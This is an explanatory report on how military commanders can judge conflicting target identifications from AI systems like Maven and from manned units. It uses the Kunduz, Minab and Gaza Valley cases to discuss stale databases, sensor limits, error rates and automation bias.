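# When an AI system and a manned unit disagree about a military target: how a commander can decide which report to trust

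## How an AI system and a manned unit come to disagree about a target

Commanders now receive judgements about targets from both manned units and AI systems. Manned units (soldiers, aircrew, ships' crews) report what they observe, directly or through their own instruments. AI systems are software that classifies objects or proposes targets from sensor data or stored intelligence. Sometimes the two disagree about the same object, and the commander has to decide which judgement to act on.

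In an invented case, a long vehicle stands under trees beside a road. An AI system analysing drone video labels it a mobile missile launcher, with a confidence score of 0.9. A reconnaissance crew on a ridge two kilometres away radios that it is a civilian truck carrying pipes. If the vehicle is a launcher, it may fire or drive off within minutes. If it is a truck, a strike will probably kill the driver and anyone with him. The commander can strike, wait for more information or let the vehicle go. The decision would be just as hard if the crew called it a launcher and the AI system labelled it a truck.

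### What the commander has to know about the vehicle

The AI system and the manned unit agree that something is there but disagree about target identification, the judgement of whether an object is friendly, hostile, neutral or civilian. Before an attack, the commander needs positive identification (PID), the degree of certainty about identity that the rules of engagement require. Rules of engagement are orders that set out when and against what a force may fight, and they serve political as well as legal purposes. According to the *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, a manual for US military lawyers, they may restrict certain targets to influence world opinion or limit escalation, so they may prohibit an attack even on an object that is certainly a launcher. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, separately requires a reasonable level of certainty that the target is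 a valid military objective, though *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* notes that authorities explain that level slightly differently.

NATO and the United States define "target" differently. NATO's doctrine for joint targeting, *AJP-3.9*, defines it as any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use a capability to create an effect. The United States entered a reservation to this definition, and its own doctrine defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the threat. A US targeting manual quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* adds that the function must bear on the commander's objectives and that the target must meet the requirements of the law of war. If an ordinary commercial truck carries reload missiles for a launcher, the crew who call it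 a truck have described it correctly, but it also performs a function for the enemy. The commander therefore needs to know what the vehicle is being used for as well as what type it is.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio query that a cooperating aircraft or vehicle answers. A missing answer does not prove that the target is hostile, because a civilian truck has no equipment to answer with and a friendly vehicle's equipment may have failed. For a moving object, a system also keeps a track, which is a record of its position, course and assigned identity. If someone assigns the wrong identity to a track, the error stays in the record as the object moves.

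Unlike the vehicle under the trees, which has only just turned up, many targets are fixed, and planners list them in advance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi, describes how this works in the US military. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises, and planners turn the result into orders for operational units. Commanders usually have more time to resolve a disagreement about a fixed target, but the AI system's report may rest on an old database entry. Entries go out of date, as at Minab in Iran, where a US missile hit a school that had once stood inside a military compound (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow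 over Pentagon's AI targeting push*).

### From sensor to label

The machine's report on the vehicle begins with a camera, which turns the scene into an array of numbers. A computer-vision model trained on many labelled images then computes how closely each region of the picture matches the patterns it has learned for each label. If the best match scores above a set threshold, the software draws a box around the region and attaches the label and the score. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency for imagery and mapping, gives a shorter description of the same sequence, in which collected data go through the models, a step called inference, and detections come out.

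A score of 0.9 measures how well the image fits a pattern. It can be read as a nine-in-ten chance that the vehicle is a launcher only if someone has compared past scores with what the objects really were. The label can also mislead, because a model whose list contains launchers and tanks but no pipe trucks may give a pipe truck the nearest label it has. Jatho and Kroll (2022) make the broader point in *Artificial Intelligence* that a system in a situation unlike anything in its training still produces an answer, but one that has no basis.

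It is hard to judge from outside how broad a model's training has been. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) describe the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software was trained on more than 800,000 frames of target images. They calculate that this many frames would last between four and nine hours if played as film. The comparison is a little unfair, since carefully chosen stills carry more variety than continuous footage (as they partly concede), but it shows that a large number of frames need not mean broad training.

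Some machine reports don't start from a picture. Maven, the main US system, also cross-references open sources with military databases to propose targets, as Defense One describes. Lavender, which the Israel Defense Forces have used, gives individual people a risk score based on phone and messaging patterns, social-media connections and frequent changes of address. Wood and colleagues caution that most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. So a commander who hears that "the AI" calls something hostile might be dealing with a seconds-old image match, an old database record or an inference from someone's phone calls. How much a crew's observation helps depends on which it is. A crew that clearly sees pipes on a flatbed can check an image label directly, but a clear view of a man in a doorway reveals very little about his phone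 records. Wood and colleagues want military debates to avoid the word "AI" as far as possible for much the same reason, since a criticism that is fair to one system may not apply to another.

### From observation to radio report

The crew on the ridge also start with an image, seen directly or on a screen. They notice the vehicle's length, cab and load, and perhaps details for which a classifier may have no label, such as a company name on the door or a driver eating his lunch. They interpret these in light of their training and what their briefing led them to expect. Then they send a short radio message with a position, a description and perhaps a word like "possible", which someone at headquarters writes down or types in. Any of these steps can go wrong. For example, the crew can misread the grid reference, or headquarters can leave out the word "possible".

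Jatho and Kroll argue that human observers and classifiers perform different tasks, so comparing their raw success rates is misleading. They say people work out why part of a scene might be worth attacking, have a rough sense of their own uncertainty, and cope better with rain on a lens or gaps in a video feed. Jatho and Kroll wrote in early 2022, and image models have improved a great deal since, so people may no longer do better on degraded images, but the tasks still differ. Tiredness, fear and expectation also affect human observers but not classifiers.

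"Human against machine" is a poor description of many of these disagreements, because the people involved also rely on machines to see and identify targets. A pilot often looks at the ground through an infrared camera, and a drone operator may be watching the same video that feeds the classifier, so one blurred image can mislead both the operator and the classifier. People also read identities off automated displays. Jatho and Kroll recount how the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the ship's automated combat system had reused the airliner's track number for a distant fighter. An operator looked up the old number and reported a descending fighter, which was correct for that track, but the ship was about to shoot at a different aircraft.

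Analysts sometimes check an AI system's label before it reaches the commander, and sometimes nobody does. Breaking Defense reported that NGA now circulates some intelligence products under a template that marks them as made and distributed without human involvement. A commander can use that marking, because a label that an analyst has confirmed is different evidence from one that nobody has checked.

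### What the Maven Smart System does and what it leaves to people

The US military's Maven Smart System brings many of these reports together on one screen. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage, and Palantir develops the software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes the system in detail. In 2024 the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite and drone feeds, and the user sees them in yellow boxes. The newsletter article *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* adds that the map outlines friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. When the user selects a detected target, an algorithm ranks the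 aircraft or weapons that could reach it. The user can compare these options by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. Users can also question the data in ordinary language through a large language model, which in spring 2026 was Anthropic's Claude. Defense One describes the model as an interface between Maven's parts and not as a source of target recommendations.

People are left to check labels, choose targets and order strikes. Pentagon policy still requires humans to select all targets, Defense One reports, but they may have little time for each one. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. That averages about one every four minutes, although many staffs would have shared the work and planners had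 listed some of the targets beforehand. CSIS cites an assessment of US Army exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. With fewer people working on each target, someone is less likely to notice that a label and a radio report disagree. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of such decisions.

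None of this shows how often Maven is right. CSIS argues that it speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but its evidence covers speed and staffing, not errors. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists models that "meet or exceed" human performance among the programme's achievements, but the agency is describing its own product. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. His analysis covers early use in Somalia, and a rise in deaths after a system arrives does not by itself show that the system caused it.

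Manned units increasingly report through the same software. Terrill (2026) notes in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marines have replaced their manual situation-report process with a Maven application. In principle, this should make a conflict easier to see, since the AI's yellow box and the crew's report can appear on one map. CSIS reports that analysts are still responsible for reviewing and validating the AI's labels, and that the software lets them do this quickly. CSIS does not explain what happens to a label when a patrol's report contradicts it.

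### Four different disagreements

The disagreement about the truck is over whether it is hostile or civilian. The answer often depends more on the truck's use than its shape, including who is driving, where it came from and what is under the tarpaulin. A classifier working frame by frame has little of this information. A crew who have watched for an hour may have a good deal of it, but a crew who glimpsed the vehicle for three seconds do not. An enemy who disguises a launcher as a truck is trying to cause this confusion.

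Suppose instead that the crew radio, "That's one of ours." The crew and the software now disagree about whether the vehicle is friendly or hostile, and somebody on the commander's own side may know the answer. The vehicle may respond to an IFF query, or its headquarters may have its position. The software may be wrong only because the vehicle's unit has not reported where it is. The danger is fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces.

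One source may also report a target where the other reports nothing. For example, the software may mark a launcher among trees where the crew see only trees. The launcher may be camouflaged, the detection may be false, or the vehicle may have left before the crew looked. If a crew with a clear view report that a clearing is empty, that is much stronger evidence that no target is there than the lack of a yellow box on the map. The box may be missing because no sensor covered the place or because the detection score fell just below the threshold.

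Sometimes one source is confident and the other is unsure. The software labels an object a launcher with a score of 0.9, and the crew radio, "Possible launcher, can't see the rear." These reports don't contradict each other, because the crew have neither confirmed nor denied the label. A commander who counts them as one vote for and one against has misread them. The two levels of confidence are also hard to compare, since nobody has put the crew's "possible" and the model's 0.9 on the same scale.

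### Two errors and who bears them

The commander can err by striking something that is not a lawful target or by failing to strike something that is. If the vehicle is a truck, a strike would harm the driver, his passengers and any bystanders. The commander may have to answer for it, and the government may suffer politically. If the vehicle is a launcher and the commander doesn't strike it, its missiles may hit the commander's own troops or people in a town far away. Waiting provides more information but doesn't guarantee avoiding either error. It also leaves the crew exposed on their ridge and gives a launcher time to fire.

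Who is harmed by a mistake depends on the kind of disagreement. If the sources disagree about whether a vehicle is hostile or friendly, either mistake can kill the commander's own soldiers, because a strike may hit a friendly vehicle and holding fire may spare an enemy one. If they disagree about whether anything is there at all, a mistaken strike may only waste a munition and reveal the firing position, unless it hits people neither source had seen.

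A commander can understand all this and still favour one source out of habit. Automation bias is relying on an automated recommendation more than its reliability warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting an algorithm's recommendation more than its reliability warrants. Wood and colleagues add that the way an interface presents a recommendation can incline people to accept it, even when the decision is formally theirs alone. Jatho and Kroll describe a related failure, in which people stop looking for information that would contradict the machine. In the vehicle example, a commander making this mistake would see the yellow box and never ask whether anyone on the ridge has called in.

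## Check that both reports have arrived and describe the same object

When the software reports a "launcher" and the crew on the ridge report a "truck", the commander can first check whether both reports describe the same object, which is simpler than working out which source is more reliable. The software may have labelled one vehicle while the crew were looking at another, or the launcher may have driven off before the crew looked. In either case, both reports could be right. The commander can also check that every report has arrived, because the reports on the screen may all agree only because the one that disagrees never got there.

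Before weighing the sources, the commander's staff should confirm that both reports concern the same place, time, object and question. They should then find out whether anyone has made a contrary report that the commander hasn't seen.

### Place, time, object and question

Both positions are estimates. The crew on the ridge work out where the vehicle is from their own location, a compass bearing and a range. At two kilometres, a bearing error of one degree moves the result about 35 metres sideways, which is enough to put the vehicle on the wrong side of a road. The drone's software calculates a position from the aircraft's location, the angle of the camera and the height of the ground, and an error in any of these shifts the result. Someone can also misread or mistype the coordinates. A wrong position is often obvious on the map because it puts the object somewhere implausible, such as a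 launcher in the middle of a pond. Staff who see this should ask for the position again, because looking for something nearby that fits better can lead them to the wrong object.

Differences in time are easier to overlook. A vehicle moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 670 metres a minute. If the drone filmed the trees at 10:02 and the crew looked at 10:09, a launcher could by then be more than four kilometres away, with a pipe truck parked in its place. Observations of a fixed site can be years apart. A message usually gives the time it was sent, but the observation may be much older. Staff should be suspicious of a report with no time of observation, and of two positions about as far apart as the vehicle could have driven between the two observations.

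Even when the place and time match, there may be two vehicles under the trees. A description like "long vehicle, green cab" could fit both, so it can't show which one the crew mean. Staff need a detail that differs between the vehicles, such as the number of axles or which way the cab is facing. If one source is sure of such a detail and the other can't find it, they are probably looking at different things. People can also attach a correct observation to the wrong record, as the operator on the *Vincennes* did with the reused track number.

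Finally, the two reports may address different questions. A crew's report that "nobody there is armed" doesn't contradict a label for the type of vehicle, because both could be true. When both reports could be true, staff can ask the crew and the analyst who runs the software the same narrow question, such as whether there is a missile tube on the vehicle at this position now. The answers will resolve some apparent conflicts and show that others are real disagreements.

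### Kunduz: the coordinates and the description

Several of these checks failed together in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015, when a US AC-130U gunship destroyed the main building of a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). No AI system was involved. The disagreement was between a set of coordinates and a spoken description. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) reconstructs it largely from the aircraft's recordings.

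Afghan special forces planned to clear a compound that insurgents had seized from the National Directorate of Security (NDS), the Afghan intelligence service. A US team supporting them was in a police compound about 500 metres away and couldn't see the objective. The team's joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), the qualified service member who directs aircraft attacking near friendly troops, radioed the objective's grid reference to the gunship. The reference was correct, and the navigator read it back correctly.

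By then, however, the crew had moved away to avoid a missile threat. Spokane Public Radio's *Attack on MSF hospital a tragic but avoidable accident, Pentagon finds* (2015) gives the distance as eight miles, far enough to make the targeting system less accurate. When the camera operator entered the grid, the camera pointed at an open field 329 metres west of the NDS compound. He searched for something that fitted better and found a large complex about 300 metres away, which was the hospital. The navigator questioned the gap between the two positions, but the fire control officer moved the stored target position to the complex, "since that's most likely what it is".

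The navigator told the JTAC that the grid led to a field and asked whether the large complex was the objective. About 15 seconds later the JTAC confirmed that it was. He couldn't see the complex, and neither could his commander, who relied on the Afghans. The crew could have exposed the mistake by reading out the grid reference of the complex they were looking at.

When the aircraft moved overhead, where its sensors were more accurate, the camera operator entered the original grid again. This time the camera showed the NDS compound, which he thought might be a prison. He told the rest of the crew and asked them to be "100% sure" of the compound before declaring anyone hostile. The navigator answered "Copy" and the pilot didn't respond. The navigator then told the JTAC that the grid had sent them to an open field, which was true of the first attempt, but he never mentioned the second.

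From then on the crew followed the description and ignored the grid. An Afghan partner had given the description through an interpreter to the US ground commander, who passed it to the JTAC, who passed it to the navigator. It consisted of an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate. The crew sensibly asked which side the gate was on, and the JTAC said north. The hospital had a covered vehicle gate on its north side, while the NDS compound's only vehicle gate was on the south. One of those involved later wrote that this had given them "100% certainty".

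This makes the mistake easier to understand, since the crew had asked for a detail that distinguished the two compounds and received a misleading answer. But they still had a grid that pointed to one compound and a description that fitted the other, and nobody told the ground team about the mismatch. Instead, the navigator asked the JTAC to confirm that the target was the large T-shaped building in the centre. The JTAC, who had never seen it, agreed. The investigators say he was relying on the Afghans' description, but in the recorded exchange the navigator is the one who mentions the shape. If the person asking supplies the detail, a "yes" is weak evidence that the other person has the same building in mind.

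The crew and the ground team also confused the question of who held a compound with the question of whether the men they were watching were fighters. When the navigator reported nine men at the complex, the JTAC replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the nine were hostile. He had a different compound in mind, and a crew member had already said he couldn't tell if the men were carrying anything.

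A special operations headquarters believed instead that the target was a prison in the south of the city and had sent a drone to watch it. The ground commander heard gunfire near the NDS compound and concluded that the enemy had pinned down the Afghan convoy there. In fact, the convoy was about nine kilometres from the compound and not under fire, and the gunship's infrared operator had been tracking it.

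The gunship began firing at 2:08 a.m. and fired 211 rounds over about half an hour. Staff from Doctors Without Borders (MSF) began calling officials at 2:19. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan counted at least 30 dead, and MSF later put the toll at 42, including 14 of its staff.

### Minab: a remark that never reached the target database

At Kunduz, the crew raised the contradiction on board the aircraft, though it got no further. The people who planned the attack on Minab, in southern Iran, seem never to have raised one. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school there. The US targeting database still listed the site as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

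The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that builders had apparently finished separating the school from the base with walls and entrances by 2017, based on commercial satellite images. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An analyst noted the changes in 2019. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, the analyst used a digital tool with no link to the official database, and the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated its database entry.

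The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering information by hand. Its intended replacement, MARS, is years late. At least two systems in which analysts record remarks on imagery have historically not been connected to the targeting database, so this was probably not the only remark that failed to reach it.

At Minab, a stored label conflicted with a human remark, but no commander had to choose between them because only the label arrived. Although no classifier contradicted a crew there, the case matters for disagreements with AI systems because software that draws on a database adopts the database's labels. A patrol's report that a building is a school could be lost in the same way, and the commander would see no sign of disagreement on the screen.

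Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that the military also missed several later chances to catch the error. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the order for such a large assault had left less time to finalise them. With Maven, staff did in minutes much of the list preparation that had once taken hours. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. Nobody knows whether such a review would have caught the error. It is also unclear whether the command used target vetting, an optional formal check of the intelligence behind a target.

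People disagree about how much AI contributed. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts who had missed the changes or failed to add them to the database. The compound had probably been on a target list for years, whereas the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. In September, officials involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

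Sources also disagree about where the targets came from. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. That is hard to reconcile with Defense One's description of the model as an interface. The New Indian Express points out that even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that an AI system picked the school independently. The label had been wrong for years before anyone fed it into Maven. It is still disputed whether people checked less carefully because they thought the software was checking for them. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, which suggests that the version in use in February didn't do this, or didn't do it well.

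Almost everything known about the US inquiry comes from unnamed officials. A general from outside Central Command led it and submitted his findings in April. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the defence secretary's advisers wanted to delay publication until after the elections at the earliest, while the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was continuing. Members of Congress are trying to force the report's release. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) claimed in March that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility, but six months later the US had not done so publicly.

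In September, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the US had failed in its duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure went beyond negligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission's findings aren't binding on the US.

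The casualty figures vary, partly because people are counting different things. *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, reports that the UN mission used the Minab prosecutor's figure of 156 dead, including 120 pupils. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children, while its earlier article gave nearly 200 dead, including an estimated 120 children. Iranian officials have often used the number 168, but not always for the same group. In NDTV's *Will Find You*, an Iranian embassy says 168 children died, while an Iranian diplomat says 168 people did. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted a journalist who said that nobody outside the regime had confirmed any total. The figures of 156 dead and 120 to 123 children now have the most support, but they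 too seem to come largely from Iranian authorities.

### Gaza Valley: when a sensor shows nothing

Sometimes the contrary report is only a screen that shows nothing. On the night of 9 June 2014, in the Gaza Valley in southern Afghanistan, the crew of a US B-1B bomber killed five American soldiers and one Afghan soldier they had been trying to support. Some of the soldiers had moved to higher ground during a firefight. The crew saw muzzle flashes there and had to work out whether they came from friendly or enemy weapons.

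The soldiers wore infrared strobes, flashing lights that friendly forces can see through night-vision goggles. The crew looked for strobes through the bomber's targeting pod, saw none, and took this as evidence that there were no friendly troops in the position. US Central Command's investigators found that the pod couldn't detect the strobes at all. The strobes give off near-infrared light, which goggles amplify, but a pod's thermal camera detects heat at much longer wavelengths. The crew had goggles too, but the bomber was too far away for them to help. Seeing no strobes gave the crew false confidence, but it wasn't the only cause. The ground team and the crew had also lost a clear understanding of where all the soldiers were.

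A sensor's failure to detect an object is evidence that the object is absent only if the sensor could have detected it. Suppose a device detects friendly strobes nine times out of ten. It will show nothing one time in ten when friendly troops are present and every time when they aren't, so a blank picture is good evidence that they aren't there. A pod that can't detect strobes shows nothing in either case, so its blank picture shouldn't change the crew's opinion.

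The same reasoning applies to missing warnings. If officials have described the Minab planning correctly, some staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was sound. That inference would have been justified only if the software had been looking for stale entries. At Kunduz, the hospital had been on the US no-strike list for a year. But the gunship had taken off 69 minutes early without charts of protected sites, and an email with the hospital's location never arrived because a communications system on board had failed. US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* adds that no red cross or similar symbol was readily visible to the crew at night. The lack of a warning was therefore no evidence that the complex wasn't a hospital.

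In the vehicle example, the software might show no launcher where the crew report one. Before treating this as a contradiction, staff should rule out a gap in coverage or a low score as the reason no box appeared on the map. They should also check whether the camera had a clear line of sight through the trees and whether the model can recognise this kind of launcher. A crew's report of "nothing there" needs similar checks, because a crew on a ridge two kilometres away can't rule out a vehicle under a camouflage net.

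### Making a lost report easier to find

Linking the databases is the obvious remedy for a case like Minab. If the analyst's tool had been connected to the targeting database, the remark could have appeared beside the label. Staff should see both until someone has determined which is right, because if remarks overwrote labels, one mistaken remark could delete a real target. But commanders can't count on having linked databases soon. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Pentagon's own targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, says that nobody has established a single system that works across all levels. Updating entries by hand is also slow. An effort begun in 2017 to refresh several thousand targets in North Korea took more than a year to cover the critical information.

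Until the tools are linked, staff can check the most important targets in each tool separately and in public sources. Albergotti notes that the Minab school appeared in a scan of Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts want software to compare each entry with sites such as Google Maps and send any anomaly to a person. This seems a good use of automation because the software doesn't have to judge whether to strike, but it will miss places that aren't on public maps.

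Labels should also carry the date of the image they are based on, not just the date staff last reviewed them. Staff looked at the Minab building several times after 2019, so a "last reviewed" date could have made the entry look current, though the planners reportedly had imagery that was seven years old. A label that read "naval facility, from an image taken seven years ago" would have given someone a reason to ask for a new image. An old label may still be right, since a concrete bunker may stay a bunker for decades, but a commander who can see the date can decide whether the site might have changed.

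A crew watching a target should read back the position they are aiming at as well as the grid they were given. At Kunduz, the usual read-back wasn't enough, because the navigator repeated the JTAC's grid perfectly and the crew then aimed somewhere else. Reading back their aiming position too would have helped. They did send that position to a headquarters at 2:07, less than a minute before they opened fire, but nobody there acknowledged it. Crews should send it to the person who supplied the original grid, early enough for that person to compare the two, and hold fire until they hear back. They should also ask open questions such as "Describe the main building", which would have tested the JTAC's knowledge in a way that "Confirm it is the T-shaped building" did not.

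The person deciding whether to attack also needs to know about any doubts over the target's identity. The analyst's remark about Minab and the camera operator's doubt over Kunduz were both available before the attacks, but neither was attached to the target where the person deciding would see it. A display could mark any target whose identity someone has questioned, give the reason and the date, and keep the mark until a named person has resolved the doubt. For radio, a rule could require crews to pass any member's doubt about a target's identity to the ground commander in that member's own words.

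A staff handling a thousand targets a day could face hundreds of these flags, many of them trivial, and would soon learn to clear them without reading them. Flagging only doubts about what the object is, and not remarks about weapons or timing, would keep the number down. It isn't known how well any of this works in practice. The person who described Palantir's new review function to the Los Angeles Times said it had already caught some anomalies, but the newspaper doesn't report how many, or how many false alarms came with them.

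## Establish how often each source is wrong

If staff have confirmed that the crew and the software are describing the same vehicle at the same moment, at least one of them is wrong about what it is. To judge which, the commander needs to know how often each source makes each kind of mistake. The hit rate is the share of hostile targets that a source calls hostile. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-hostile objects that it calls hostile. Both rates should come from targets and conditions similar to those in the current case.

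### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose two sources each classify the same 200 vehicles, 100 of which are hostile. One source labels vehicles hostile much more readily than the other, but each classifies 160 correctly.

| | Cautious source | Eager source |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| "Hostile" reports that are right | 70 of 80 (88%) | 90 of 120 (75%) |
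| "Not hostile" reports that are right | 90 of 120 (75%) | 70 of 80 (88%) |

A report of "hostile" is wrong one time in eight when it comes from the cautious source and one time in four when it comes from the eager source. For reports of "not hostile", the eager source is wrong less often. Either source could be the crew or the software.

The last two rows would change if fewer of the vehicles were hostile, and Bayes' rule gives the new values. Overall accuracy also depends on the share of vehicles that are hostile. On a road where 5 vehicles in 100 are hostile, a source that calls every vehicle harmless is 95% accurate but never finds a launcher. A hit rate alone can mislead too, because software that labels every vehicle a launcher has a hit rate of 100%.

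The software's error rates depend on its settings. If staff lower the score at which a yellow box appears, the software finds more launchers but also mislabels more trucks as launchers. Similarly, a crew told to report anything suspicious will have more hits and more false alarms than a crew told to report only what they are sure of.

A source's average accuracy can also hide poor accuracy in particular conditions. Jatho and Kroll imagine a system that is 98% accurate on a set of test scenarios where a trained person is 88% accurate, and ask whether an operator can assume that the system is also better in the situation at hand. Invented numbers show why the operator cannot. Suppose the system is right 99.9% of the time about vehicles in the open, which make up 95% of the test images, and 62% of the time about vehicles under trees, which make up the other 5%. Its average is still 98%, but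 a person who is right 88% of the time in both settings is the better source for a vehicle under trees.

### What the published figures measure

In the best-known comparison of Maven with people, Maven correctly identified objects in tests about 60% of the time and human analysts did so 84% of the time, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter article that summarises a Bloomberg report from early 2024. Articles were still repeating the 60% figure in March 2026, during the war with Iran. The analysts worked with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven in live-fire exercises.

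The figures don't include a false-alarm rate. They also don't separate the objects Maven failed to detect from those it detected but mislabelled, although only a wrong label could lead someone to strike a truck. The 84% is for analysts, so it may not apply to a crew looking at a vehicle from a ridge. Image models have improved a good deal since 2024, so 60% may now be too low for Maven. No newer public test seems to give both of Maven's error rates.

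Older figures are lower still. In 2019, Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI* reported that Maven's former director admitted the early versions were right a little more than half the time. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), citing the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. These figures are useful mainly as a warning about how far accuracy can fall when the surroundings change.

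Dagens' *US Army says it is “drowning in data”, forcing shift to AI* reports that after a recent exercise in Europe, officials said they wanted AI and human assessments to agree as much as 90% to 95% of the time across large sets of targets. A high agreement rate doesn't establish how often either source is wrong, because they can agree and both be wrong. If analysts are right 84% of the time and the software agrees with them on 95% of yes-or-no questions, the software's own accuracy could be anywhere from 79% to 89%. A commander also can't tell from the agreement rate which source to believe in the remaining 5% of cases, where the two conflict.

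Measured error rates for soldiers and aircrew are harder to find. Brigadier General Richard Ross Coffman, who led the Army's work on future armoured vehicles, told a conference that people scanning through a gunsight pick up "somewhere between 80 and 85 percent" of targets, according to Breaking Defense. The figure comes without details of the targets, the distance or the number of people tested, and it concerns noticing a target, which is easier than identifying it. Still, it suggests that trained people miss about one target in six even when searching is their whole task, so it doesn't support assuming that a crew is right just because it is there.

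Shabibi describes a 2019 case from the US raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Most surveillance was trained on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who later said that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, which would have counted as a success in a test of detection, but the vehicle was wrongly treated as hostile.

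### What makes each source worse

A classifier does worst on scenes unlike those in its training images. Maven's training data emphasised deserts, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, and its success rate drops elsewhere. Ukrainian forces received a basic version after Russia's 2022 invasion, and The Independent's *We want to use it for everything* reports that results were mixed and that snow was one of the problems. Snow covers a vehicle's markings, softens its outline and makes the background different from those in the training images.

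Training a model on snowy images should help it in snow, but perhaps not in other conditions. Jatho and Kroll report that models trained on one kind of image distortion can match or beat people on that kind without improving on others. They also cite research in which models did worse on new images collected in the same way as the old ones, while people's performance held up. This research dates from 2018 and 2020, so the gap may have narrowed. A commander should still want test results from images that the developers never used.

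An enemy can deliberately cause both kinds of error. Camouflage lowers the hit rate by hiding launchers, and decoys raise the false-alarm rate by imitating them. Camouflage and decoys work on people too, though not always equally well. A wooden launcher might fool a model that has learned the outline but not a crew who notice that it has left no tyre tracks, while a thermal camera might detect a warm engine under a net that hides the vehicle from the crew. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can also make a model give the wrong label. Combining several sensors gives the enemy more to fake, but Jatho and Kroll warn that it also creates more ways to deceive the system, and they consider it an open question which effect is larger.

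The crew's accuracy depends most on distance. At two kilometres, a vehicle 12 metres long looks about two-thirds as wide as the full moon. Without binoculars, a person with good eyesight can make out details no smaller than about 60 centimetres at that range, so a missile tube and a bundle of pipes may look much the same. The commander should ask how far the crew are from the target and what they are looking through before deciding how much weight to give their report.

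Fatigue probably affects hit and false-alarm rates differently than fear does. Tired observers attend less closely, so they miss more targets and confuse similar vehicles more often. Frightened observers may still see well but need less evidence to call something hostile, which raises both rates. A "hostile" report from a crew under fire is therefore weaker evidence than the same report from that crew in safety, and a "not hostile" report is stronger evidence.

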